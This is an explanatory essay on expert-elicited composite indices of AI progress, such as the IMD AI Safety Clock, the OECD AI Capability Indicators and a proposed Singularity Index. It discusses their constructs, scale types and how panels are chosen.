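# Expert-Elicited Composite Indices of Progress Toward Advanced AI

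## What an expert-elicited index is and where the idea comes from

An expert-elicited index of AI progress is a single measure that an organisation publishes after asking experts to score how capable or how dangerous AI has become and combining their scores. It can be a grade, a decimal between 0 and 1, or the position of a clock hand. For example, the business school IMD (2026) in Lausanne, Switzerland, moved its AI Safety Clock two minutes forward on 16 March 2026, to 18 minutes to midnight, where it still stood in early September.

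Midnight on this clock is the point at which uncontrolled artificial general intelligence (AGI) could seriously harm humanity. AGI usually means AI that matches people across the full range of mental and social abilities, and IMD uses "uncontrolled" to mean that the system acts without human oversight. IMD attributed the move to four major model releases within 25 days; the spread of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) into ordinary business software; the growing use of AI in robots, infrastructure and weapons; and a widening gap between European and American regulation.

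It is less clear what "18 minutes" means. In the questions and answers that accompany its *AI Safety Clock*, IMD writes that "we do not claim to predict uncontrolled AGI". It would therefore reject extrapolating from the clock's move from 29 minutes in September 2024 (IMD, 2024) to 18 in March 2026, which would put midnight around August 2028. The minutes are not a probability either. IMD describes a dashboard that follows over 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, together with desk research and expert opinion, but it gives neither the number of experts nor the rule for converting these inputs into minutes. Readers can safely conclude that a team at IMD judged the danger to be nearer in March 2026 than in September 2025, when the clock stood at 20 minutes (IMD, 2025), but not how much nearer, because a minute on this clock has no definition.

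### The parts of an index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades AI companies on their safety practices. It is a *composite index*, meaning one number that combines scores on several *domains*, the components that experts score separately. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, received 2.66 on a scale from 0 to 4.3, the average of its scores in six domains. It got a C+ in Risk Assessment and a D+ in Existential Safety, which concerns preparation for extreme risks from future systems.

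*Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for collecting experts' judgements in a form that can be combined. For example, on 3 June the Future of Life Institute sent its reviewers sheets of evidence and asked them to give each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise. The *panel* is the group of experts whose judgements enter the index, in this case the seven researchers and governance specialists who served as reviewers.

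A *wave* is one complete round of elicitation, after which the index may change. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents the eighth wave of a standing panel that answers questions about AI, and repeats a question from the first wave to show whether opinion has shifted. The *endpoint* is the state of the world that the top of the scale, or midnight on a clock, represents. The Singularity Index that Caruso (2026) presented in *Frontier Watch* runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the threshold of superintelligence, roughly AI far beyond human ability. A reading of 0.5 would mean that the panel judges half the distance to that threshold to have been covered.

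### Benchmark scores, dates and single opinions

Newspapers tend to report these readings alongside other numbers about AI that look similar but mean something else. The most similar is an index calculated by formula from benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which a program or an answer key scores AI systems. The best known index of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Globaia, a website that charts the data, Epoch fits one capability score per model from its results on many benchmarks, and estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the models that took several of them. The method depends on this overlap. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B connect the two, and the difficulty of A and C can be included in the comparison. Epoch then fixes two points by convention,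 Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

People use such an index to compare models on existing tests. A gain of ten points is half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, but because the scale has no endpoint, nobody can tell from that gain how far there is still to go to AGI or to anything else. An expert panel claims to supply an estimate of that remaining distance.

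Panels can also assess abilities that have few tests. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* makes this argument for the AI Capability Indicators, a set of scales on which the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, compares AI with human abilities. Language and vision have decades of benchmarks, but social interaction and creativity have few formal tests, and even AI researchers are unsure how benchmark results relate to performance in real situations. The OECD therefore uses whatever evidence it can find and expert judgement to fill the gaps.

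This is a reasonable case, but a panel's scores can't be checked by repeating the exercise, as benchmark results can be by anyone with access to the models. Nobody can rerun a panel as it was in March 2026, before its members had seen what came next. The two kinds of index also overlap, since people choose which benchmarks go into a computed index, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had benchmark results among their evidence. The difference is whether a formula or a person turns the evidence into a score at the last step.

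A forecast of a date also differs from an index. The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists say when they expect AGI, which requires a view on how fast AI will progress as well as how far it has left to go. Suppose two experts both place AI at 0.6 on a scale that ends at superintelligence. One thinks that AI will soon do most AI research and that the remaining 0.4 will take three years. The other thinks that the hardest problems come last and that it will take thirty. Converting an index score into a date, or a date into a score, therefore requires an assumption about the speed of progress that the index does not contain.

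Caruso argues that a forecast is worth having if it includes a definition and a date people can check, and if the forecaster loses something by being wrong. By that standard, an index reading is weaker than a forecast, because a reading of 0.6 will never be proven false. Caruso concedes most of this, describing his index as a structured collective judgement and what it measures as contestable. However, a forecast for 2050 is not much easier to check in 2026.

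Most of the public hears the opinions of individual experts. IMD collects examples: Elon Musk's estimate of a 20 to 30 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of human extinction within thirty years without strict regulation, and Ray Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029. Each is one person's belief about a different event, so the figures cannot be compared directly. An elicitation procedure at least asks every expert the same question.

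IMD combines opinions because research has found combined assessments more accurate, especially when the assessors work independently, and because it is hard to know in advance which assessor to trust. Caruso's reason is that company heads can have a financial interest in what they predict. He points out that Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, put superintelligence about ten years away in 2024 and about two years away by mid-2026, while SoftBank was using the prospect in a pitch to investors. A panel without such interests would remove that distortion but not the errors its members share, and averaging the views of ten people who have all read the same things may produce little more than one opinion. Caruso acknowledges this problem. He also discloses that he has a financial interest in people preferring his index to the statements of company heads.

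### Delphi, the Doomsday Clock and the rating of countries

The practice of questioning experts by a fixed procedure goes back to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked largely for the US Air Force in its early years. In the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer at RAND asked seven experts to imagine themselves as Soviet planners and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The experts answered questionnaires separately, received information drawn from the others' answers, without names, and revised their estimates over several rounds. The procedure was meant to let them learn facts they had overlooked, as they might in a discussion, without deferring to the most senior or most talkative participant.

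RAND called the procedure Delphi, after the Greek oracle. The estimates differed widely in the first round and were much closer by the last, but nobody could tell whether they had become more accurate. Dalkey and Helmer could not publish the experiment until 1963 because of its subject. In 1964, Helmer and Theodore Gordon applied the method to long-range forecasts of science and technology, including automation. The Singularity Index most clearly resembles Delphi in collecting separate answers and combining them later.

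The clock face comes from the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists created in 1947. The magazine's founders in 1945 included scientists from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic weapons. According to The Telegraph India's *Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse*, the clock's first setting was seven minutes to midnight. In the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), the magazine's Science and Security Board announced the 85-second setting of 27 January 2026, the closest to midnight so far.

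Mint's *What is the Doomsday clock?* recounts that the physicist and editor Eugene Rabinowitch set the clock alone for its first quarter-century, until his death in 1973. The magazine's leadership then took over, and the current expert panel, the Board, has set it only since 2008. Mint describes the clock as a call to action rather than a prediction, which makes it hard to fault for catastrophes that have not happened. Critics have called it a stunt based on subjective assessments, and The Telegraph India reports a concern that repeated warnings of annihilation will wear out their audience. IMD took the clock as its model because it had succeeded in raising awareness, and now faces the same complaints.

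The idea also draws on country ratings. Freedom House, an American organisation, has scored political rights and civil liberties around the world every year since the 1970s. Transparency International began its Corruption Perceptions Index in 1995 by combining surveys of experts and business people. V-Dem, a research project in Gothenburg, asks thousands of country specialists about separate aspects of democracy and uses a statistical model to combine their answers. These projects developed many of the methods for scoring domains separately and combining the scores.

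They also had an advantage that most AI indices lack. If some experts rate several countries that others also rate, a statistician can detect that one expert is generally severe and correct for it. An index of how far AI as a whole has come has only one object to rate. A low score from one panelist could come from severity or from a real difference of opinion about AI, and a statistician can't tell which from the score alone.

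### Six instruments and how well they fit

Six instruments now in use draw on these traditions in different proportions. Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* departs furthest from the expert panel and appears on a website where people forecast the answers to precisely worded questions. The Singularity Index belongs to Q16 PBC, a company that recruits volunteers for its panel and excludes employees of the laboratories it assesses.

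| Instrument | Publisher | What is scored | Who scores it | Form of the result | Update schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday Clock | Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | Danger of man-made global catastrophe, including nuclear war, climate change and AI | Science and Security Board, which consults a Board of Sponsors | Time to midnight: 85 seconds in January 2026 | Yearly |
| AI Safety Clock | IMD | Nearness of serious harm from uncontrolled AGI | IMD team, with a news dashboard and outside expert opinion | Minutes to midnight: 18 in March 2026 | "Regularly or as developments necessitate" |
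| AI Capability Indicators | OECD | AI performance compared with nine human abilities | Network of over 50 experts, from test results and judgement | Nine separate levels from 1 to 5 | Regular cycle planned, with a first update due in early 2026 |
| AGI Readiness Index | Metaculus | How prepared the world will be if AGI arrives in 2030 | Forecasters on the website | One value from eight weighted questions | Moves with the forecasts; weekly change displayed |
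| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Safety practices of nine AI companies in six domains | Seven independent reviewers | Letter grade and score for each company | Twice a year |
| Singularity Index | Q16 PBC | Share of the distance to superintelligence already covered, in five domains | At least ten qualified volunteers | Median between 0 and 1, with the spread of scores | Quarterly, after each wave |

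Several of these are only partly expert-elicited composite indices. The AGI Readiness Index is a composite, but Metaculus pools predictions from forecasters, who need no other qualification, and experts contributed mainly at the start. In a workshop at The Curve, a gathering in November 2024, participants considered what they would ask an oracle about the world just before AGI arrived, then narrowed their questions to eight. Relying on forecasts is partly an advantage, because the answers to the questions eventually become known.

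The OECD's indicators draw on expert judgment but do not combine it into a total score. They rate AI on nine separate scales, so it can be at level 3 for one ability and level 2 for another. The ratings released in June 2025 describe the AI of November 2024, which is a long time ago in this field. Two OECD indices with similar names are easy to confuse with these indicators, but neither measures overall AI progress. The OECD.AI Index, which OECD (2026) introduced in February, measures national AI ecosystems, and the AI Capability Gap Index concerns the match between AI and particular occupations, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*.

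The two clocks have the opposite defect, because they publish a total without scores for its parts. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and IMD explain their settings at length, area by area, but without a score for each area, an outsider cannot reconstruct the result or find out which area moved it. The AI Safety Index has both a total and scores for its parts, but it grades what companies do about risk, so all nine companies could improve their grades in a year when AI itself became more dangerous.

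As designed, the Singularity Index comes closest to the full definition, with a panel, separate domains, an endpoint, waves and a single overall number. It is also the least tested in practice. Caruso called its public reading preliminary in July 2026, when the company was still assembling its first full wave. Q16 PBC scheduled the first complete quarterly cycle for 1 to 31 October 2026.

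## What the number stands for

If Q16 PBC's October cycle goes to plan, it will produce a number such as 0.6. Readers will take this to mean that AI has covered 60 per cent of the distance to superintelligence, but whether it can mean that depends on what the panel scored and what kind of scale it used.

### Capability, risk and readiness

A *construct* is what an index is meant to measure. AI indices use three constructs, which publishers often mix. *Capability* is what AI systems can do. *Risk* is how likely harm is and how bad it would be. *Readiness* is how well governments, companies and other institutions have prepared.

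Capability, risk and readiness can move in opposite directions. Suppose a company builds a model that finds software security holes far better than any earlier one, and for six months gives it only to the firms that maintain the software. Capability rises, but the risk of a major AI-assisted break-in over the following year may well fall, because the firms close the holes before attackers have a tool as good. If the government meanwhile shuts the agency that would coordinate the response to a break-in, readiness also falls. To express all of this in one number, experts would have to weigh the changes against each other, and there is no reason to think they would all do it the same way.

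IMD's clock combines capability and readiness into a single figure in minutes. IMD's reasons for moving it in March 2026 included new models, which bear on capability, and a gap between European and American regulation, which bears on readiness. The AGI Readiness Index separates readiness from capability more cleanly. Metaculus asks its forecasters to assume that AGI arrives in 2030, so the index need not fall if rapid progress persuades everyone that AGI will come sooner.

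Caruso also tries to keep the constructs separate by building the Singularity Index's headline number from five capability domains and reporting governance and international competition alongside it as context. The agency's closure in the example above would therefore not change his number.

But only three of his five domains describe what systems can do: reasoning, autonomy and the ability of AI to improve itself. "Infrastructure & compute" concerns the chips and data centres used to build them. "Capability trajectory" seems to be about how fast abilities are growing, which is different from how far they have advanced. A panelist who saw progress accelerate would have a reason to raise that score even if the systems could do nothing new. Caruso could reply that speed and investment help in estimating how much work remains. That is true, but including them makes the index partly a forecast,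 and he says it is not one.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the arithmetic their numbers allow. On an *ordinal* scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. The runner who finished second was slower than the winner, but finishing places don't show by how much. On an *interval* scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. The Epoch Capabilities Index is intended to be an interval scale. A *ratio* scale, such as length or weight, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" and "60 per cent of" make sense.

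The distinction matters when averaging levels. Suppose system A reaches level 3 on each of two ordinal scales, while system B reaches level 1 on one and level 4 on the other. A averages 3 and B averages 2.5, so A ranks higher. But the numbers only show the order of the levels, and 1, 2, 3, 10, 20 would show it just as well as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. With those labels, A still averages 3 but B averages 5.5, so B ranks higher although neither system has changed.

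The OECD's five levels are ordinal. "60 per cent of the distance" is a ratio statement, the most demanding of the three kinds. Caruso commits himself to this kind of statement by defining the score as the share of the distance already closed.

### What Q16 PBC publishes

Q16 PBC is a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside profit. It publishes the headline reading of the Singularity Index for free and sells the underlying analysis in a paid tier called "Pro". Caruso argues that a company with no AI model of its own, and no funding round that depends on a particular date, has an incentive to be accurate. That seems right about dates, but a subscription product about superintelligence probably sells better when the reading rises than when it stays flat. Caruso leaves readers to weigh his interest.

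Caruso writes the top of the scale as Ω. He calls the index a hybrid of expert judgement and observable signals of what the leading systems can do, but his launch post gives no rule for combining the two. He admits that Ω is "not crisply operationalized", meaning that nobody has specified which observations would show that AI had reached it. He warns that experts tend to be overconfident and badly calibrated about unprecedented situations, and he considers publishing the spread of their scores only a partial remedy. He most wants critics to challenge the choice of experts, specifically who counts as qualified and how far an unrepresentative pool shifts the median. He advises readers to treat early readings as preliminary, with wide uncertainty.

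The first full wave is too recent to judge. Q16 PBC planned a practice round for September, before the October cycle. Web and news searches in the first week of October found no confirmation that the cycle had started. They also found no published result, as expected with more than three weeks left.

### Four premises behind "0.6"

For 0.6 to be a share of a distance, there has to be a defined endpoint, a defined zero, steps of equal size between them, and a single path from one to the other. Given all four, the score is a simple fraction:

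share closed = (today − start) / (end − start)

Superintelligence has no agreed threshold, as NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* notes, and the proposed thresholds differ widely. Scientific American describes it as a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do every digital task. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher whom NDTV interviewed, cares less about performance on individual tasks than about whether a system has the mix of skills, such as persuasion and cybersecurity, to act strategically and independently. The economist William Nordhaus looked for an "economic singularity", the point after which AI makes economic growth keep accelerating. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*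 follows his idea, using direct measures of economic impact.

Suppose two panelists agree on every fact about today's systems. One is thinking of the automation of AI research and answers 0.8. The other is thinking of economic growth, sees little change in it so far, and answers 0.3. They disagree only about what a word means, but the publisher reports a median of 0.55 and a wide spread, and readers conclude that experts disagree about AI.

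The best reply is that changes in the index are meaningful even if its level may not be. If each panelist keeps their own definition of superintelligence, a rise in the median from one wave to the next still shows that they think AI has advanced. This holds as long as the same people keep answering and don't raise their standard as AI improves. But they may well raise it. Many people once thought that a machine would need real intelligence to play grandmaster chess, and changed their minds after one did.

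A more reliable remedy is to define the endpoint in writing. The OECD chose human ability as its top level, partly because human abilities stay relatively fixed while AI changes. It objects that a 2024 definition from Google DeepMind, under which superhuman AGI "outperforms 100% of humans" at all tasks, is too abstract to measure in practice. This objection partly applies to the OECD's own level 5, where AI reproduces every aspect of a human ability. Nordhaus's endpoint is the easiest to observe because statistical offices already publish growth figures, but it could arrive late because businesses may take years to reorganise around a new technology. The index would read low in the meantime.

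Caruso places 1.0 at the threshold of superintelligence but does not say where 0 lies. It could be a world without computers, the first AI programs of the 1950s, or the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. On a hypothetical scale, those early programs might stand at 0, the ChatGPT of 2022 at 40, today's systems at 60 and superintelligence at 100. AI would then have closed 60/100 of the distance, or 0.6, counting from the early programs, but 20/60, or about 0.33, counting from ChatGPT.

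A publisher can answer that the zero may be a convention, as it is on a thermometer, provided it stays fixed. If AI climbs ten points in one year and five in the next, the first year's rise is twice the second's wherever the zero is set. The index can therefore still show progress speeding up or slowing down, but it can't justify saying that AI is "60 per cent of the way".

**Equal steps.** That answer assumes that the step from 0.5 to 0.6 is as large as the step from 0.8 to 0.9, and it is hard to say what that would mean. Suppose a panel judges AI by the longest job it can finish unaided, and that this was one second for early programs, is one hour for today's systems and will be 1,000 hours for superintelligence. Measured in hours, AI has covered 0.1 per cent of the distance. Measured in doublings, it has completed about 12 and has about 10 left, so it has covered about 54 per cent. Both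 measures are valid. Unless the publisher tells panelists which to use, each will choose one, possibly without realizing it.

Effort is no better as a unit, because nobody knows how hard the remaining problems are until someone has solved them. An index without equal steps can use descriptions to define its scores instead. The publisher describes what AI would be able to do at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and panelists say which description fits. A score of 0.6 then means that AI has passed the description for 0.5 but not yet reached the one for 0.75. The scale is then ordinal, much like the OECD's, rather than a ratio scale, but two panelists who say 0.6 will mean roughly the same thing.

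Expressing progress as a fraction of a distance also assumes that AI is moving along one line. Turner calls AI's abilities "spiky" because he considers the systems already superintelligent in many ways in mathematics but still lacking in aspects of common sense. Different kinds of system also lead in different abilities. In the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, programs that follow explicit logical rules reach level 2 in problem solving, while large language models, the technology behind chatbots, reach only level 1. The top system for creativity is AlphaZero, which plays board games. The OECD cautions that abilities found in narrow applications may not combine easily into one general system, so adding up the best of each could overstate any actual system's progress.

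AI might also become good enough at AI research to supply its own missing abilities, in which case low scores elsewhere would be a poor measure of the distance left. Or a single gap, such as the inability to learn from experience, could hold back everything else.

The defence is to treat the headline number as a summary of several separate scores. A school can report a pupil's average mark without believing that pupils progress along a single scale, and the average is useful as long as the separate marks come with it. For the Singularity Index, this would mean publishing the five domain scores and their weights alongside the total. All Caruso has said about the weights is that reasoning gets the largest.

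An index that fails all four premises can still be informative. If the same experts placed AI at 0.5 in one quarter and at 0.6 in the next, readers can conclude that these experts think AI has advanced, but not that it has 40 per cent of the way left to go.

### How the OECD built and rated its nine scales

The OECD avoided most of these problems by attempting less. Its AI and the Future of Skills team spent five years on the indicators with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists. Later reviewers and contributors brought the number of outside experts to more than 50. They chose nine human abilities, from language to handling objects, and wrote a five-level scale for each.

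The levels are ordered by how difficult the tasks are for AI. Level 1 holds problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving pages in Google Search. Level 5 describes AI that can do everything the human ability covers. The boundaries between levels mark differences in kind, so a system can't move up a level just by getting faster. Benchmarks often exist for the middle levels but frequently not for the upper ones, where the experts relied on estimates.

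The experts rated AI at the highest level at which it performed robustly and reliably, and any type of AI could count. They used formal tests, competitions and studies of individual systems, and judged whether each test supported the claim that its makers drew from it. The OECD gives two versions of the rule for passing a level. *Overview of current AI capabilities* requires a system to reliably have *most* aspects of the capability described at that level, while the OECD's account of its method requires *all* of them. For language, the experts put large language models on the border between levels 2 and 3 and gave them a 3 because they met most of the description, but under the stricter rule they would have received a 2.

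The ratings describe AI in November 2024:

| Ability | Level | Leading systems | What held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Large language models such as GPT-4o | Weak analytical reasoning; false statements ("hallucinations"); no learning while in use |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models; social robots such as Sony's AIBO | Language models lack a body, a sense of identity and much social perception; the robots solve only basic problems |
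| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based programs for logistics and for checking designs | Language models met some level 3 requirements but were too unreliable |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | Language models, at level 2, rarely depart far from existing human work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models and AI agents | Trouble with unfamiliar information and with evaluating their own knowledge |
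| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | No step-by-step learning from contact with the world; no awareness of gaps in their knowledge |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | No improvement from their own feedback; trouble with large changes in lighting or objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in controlled factories | Trouble with clutter, movement and objects of varying shape and weight |
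| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation | Unreliable at multi-step tasks and at working with people |

The reasons are more useful than the numbers. They show, for instance, that the 3 for creativity is based on a system from 2017, so later progress in language models did not affect it.

All nine ratings are 2 or 3. The OECD explains that the experts put what AI had already achieved into the lower levels and what remained into the upper ones, so the ratings were bound to land near the middle and don't show that AI is about halfway to human ability. If the same group had written its scales ten years earlier, AI would probably have come out near the middle then too.

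In late 2024, 25 researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed the draft. Some judged the whole framework, and others judged the scales in their own field. The OECD acknowledges substantial weaknesses. Several abilities overlap, and the scales take no account of AI systems that work together. Some scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert, so "human level" means different things on different scales. The OECD also expects many AI researchers to disagree with the ratings and with how it divided the levels. It released the indicators as a beta version in June 2025. That version leaves out a tenth scale, for consciousness, which exists as a draft in the OECD technical report.

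The experts considered an early "reasoning" model, the preview of OpenAI's o1, and found it still too brittle for level 3 in problem solving. They left its successor o3, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, to the next edition, which the OECD planned for early 2026. That edition doesn't seem to have appeared. OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which readers were commenting on in February 2026, still described a beta version and named updating it as one of two priorities for the year. By June the project page, OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, had a new measure for occupations but no new ratings, and searches in early October found none elsewhere.

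The ratings are therefore nearly two years old. Turner told NDTV that internal OpenAI models had recently solved several mathematical problems that had been open for decades, after a few hours' work. Mathematics is only one kind of problem solving, and the OECD also requires reliability. Even so, it would be surprising if its experts ranked today's models below rule-based planning software again.

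### What the OECD gains and loses without a total

The OECD reports nine separate ratings and doesn't combine them, which avoids arithmetic that its scales can't support. The ratings average 2.4, but this figure would treat a level 3 in vision as equal to a level 3 in language, and the scales aren't aligned that way. The clearest example is hallucination, which the experts expect AI to stop only at level 5 of the knowledge scale, while the metacognition scale puts the critical evaluation of knowledge, a closely related ability, at level 3. The OECD admits that it may have to harmonise the scales. Keeping the ratings separate also means that the OECD doesn't have to decide how many points of language a point of manipulation is worth. An education ministry can look up the rating for language, and a factory owner the one for manipulation, without having to extract it from a combined score.

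The drawback is that the indicators don't show whether AI as a whole has moved and by how much, which is what most people ask. The five levels are also so broad that language models, which entered level 3 at its lower edge, could improve enormously before anyone gave them a 4. Careless readers can still misread a profile. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, a summary on an EU website, lists creativity among the areas where AI lags, although the OECD rated it as highly as language.

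People who want a total will make one, as the OECD itself has done for jobs. *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares the nine ratings with what each occupation requires and turns the shortfalls into an AI Capability Gap Index, where a low value means that AI is close to what the job demands. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* reports a gap of 2.0 for production work, 2.6 for sales, 5.8 for legal work and 6.4 for community and social services. These figures don't establish that AI is almost three times as far from legal work as from production work, because that would again require a ratio scale. The ranking is safer, provided it stays the same when the levels are spaced differently.

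This total has one advantage over "distance to superintelligence" because people can observe its endpoint, which is what a particular job requires. Its purpose is also modest. Digital Watch reports that the OECD presents it as a measure of potential exposure, not a forecast of job losses.

The OECD suggests that, for AI as a whole, level 5 on every scale could serve as a benchmark for AGI. This requires no averaging, since the lowest of the nine ratings decides the result. The test is strict, because an AI that outperformed every scientist and lawyer would still fail if robots couldn't clear a cluttered table. That failure would not warn anyone about what such an AI might do.

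### Tests in place of a panel

In another approach, experts design the scale, but models are scored with tests. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (October 2025), defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, mathematics, working memory and the storage of new long-term memories. Tests measure how much of each ability a model has, and each ability contributes up to 10 per cent to the model's total AGI score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60 per cent.

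This meets two of the four premises better than an expert panel does, because the endpoint is written down and zero means that a system earned nothing on any of the tests. The steps are equal only because the paper's rules make every point count the same, which doesn't show that the last ten points will be as easy to gain as the first. There is plainly no single path, since both models scored zero on long-term memory storage while doing well in other areas. Hendrycks and his colleagues warn that a system scoring 90 per cent could still have a kind of amnesia if the missing tenth were memory.

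The AGI score still depends on expert judgement, which goes into choosing the abilities, tests and weights at the start. This lets a critic who thinks memory should count double recalculate the score in a minute, which nobody can do with a judgement in a panelist's head. However, the score leaves out physical skills, which the OECD includes, and it stops at the level of an educated adult, so it can't measure how far AI has come towards superintelligence.

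Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026) also starts from ten cognitive abilities but gives no total. Its method is to give AI systems and a representative sample of adults the same broad range of tasks for each ability, then see where each system falls among the human results. This produces a profile like the OECD's, but each entry has a clearer meaning. "Better than 70 per cent of adults at this set of tasks" is still ordinal, but it makes clear which humans the system is compared with, which the OECD's reviewers had found unclear. An outsider might want somebody else to run the tests, since Google DeepMind builds some of the systems they would rank.

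Many of the tests don't exist yet. Google DeepMind launched a public competition to design them for the five abilities where it saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions (planning and self-control, for example) and social cognition. Learning, metacognition and social skill are also on the OECD's list. Until good tests exist, any index covering such abilities has to rely on people's judgement, and its readings will depend on who is asked and how.

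## Choosing the panel and asking the questions

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people who had attended ICML, IJCAI or HLAI in 2018. The first two conferences covered AI broadly, while HLAI was about human-level AI. Which conference people had attended made a statistically significant difference to every forecast. The HLAI group expected AI to take over human work sooner and was more certain of its dates. People who study human-level AI probably know more about it than other researchers do, but many of them also chose the subject because they thought it achievable, so a panel drawn from them is likely to be both better informed and more optimistic.

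### Who counts as an expert

A panel can also overrepresent the people who most want to answer. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers when machines would reach human-level intelligence. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of their 170 respondents were among the hundred most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI and was also the keenest to take part.

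A publisher can at least write down its eligibility rule before recruiting. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. To qualify, a person needed either two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory, government agency or think tank, or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Because the rule is stated, outsiders can see who qualifies and judge whether the threshold is too low. Neither Caruso nor Q16 PBC gives a minimum. For the Singularity Index, Caruso asks for "relevant expertise in frontier AI capabilities, governance, or forecasting", and Q16 PBC asks applicants to send a few lines about themselves.

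Expertise also varies by domain. A governance specialist, for example, has no special insight into chips and data centres. Saeri and colleagues let people rate the severity only of risks they said they knew about, which left between 34 and 163 raters per risk. In a separate question, everyone picked the three of all 24 risks that worried them most. Overreliance on AI came eighth in that vote but twentieth in the severity ratings. Because the questions differ, the change of raters may not fully explain the gap, but it is still a reason for caution about any index whose panelists all score every domain.

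Matching experts to domains has two drawbacks. People often study a danger because they already think it is serious, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their specialists may be especially worried about their own areas. Matching also requires a large panel. If the Singularity Index had its minimum of ten panelists and matched them to its five domains, some domains might get only two or three scores.

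### Who replies

The research group AI Impacts avoids judging who is an expert. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 by writing to every author it could reach from leading conferences and, from 2023, one journal. In 2023 it contacted about 20,000 people, and 2,778 (roughly 15 per cent) replied.

A low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose 15 per cent of the people invited to a survey reply, and 60 per cent of those expect AGI by 2040. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 9 per cent, if none of the non-respondents agree, to 94 per cent, if all of them do. Neither extreme is likely, but a publisher needs evidence about the non-respondents before claiming that the survey represents the field.

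AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how the group tried to reduce and check for response bias in its 2023 survey. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about catastrophe would have no special reason to accept. The group offered payment, sent reminders, and looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't answered. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate, and people with a first degree from Asia replied at 84 per cent of it. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected advanced AI sooner than other respondents did, so a higher response rate among them would probably have made the overall forecast earlier.

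AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similar was 5 per cent, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that the result did not come from worried activists rushing to respond. But people who consider such questions silly may still have deleted the email. In 2024 AI Impacts provided a link where people who declined could say why, but only about a dozen did.

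That survey had a response rate of 10 per cent. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey.

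Open calls for volunteers make non-response impossible to measure. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could trace, 163 completed the survey, but nobody knows how many others saw the public sign-up form and ignored it. The Singularity Index has the same problem because Q16 PBC advertised for panelists on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already think that advanced AI could arrive soon and be dangerous.

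A standing panel can also change by losing members. Suppose ten panelists give scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so the median is 0.5. If the two lowest scorers leave before the next wave and the others keep their scores, the median rises to 0.55, and a newspaper could report that superintelligence has come closer. The publisher can prevent this by calculating the change only from people who answered both waves.

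### Employees of AI laboratories

Caruso objects to company heads, and Q16 PBC extends that objection to laboratory employees by excluding them. Many employees have the same financial interest because they own stock. If their shares would be worth far more when investors believed superintelligence was near, they have a motive, possibly unconscious, to give high scores. Employees may also worry about contradicting their employer, even in a confidential questionnaire, and several colleagues from one company may bring the same view to a small panel.

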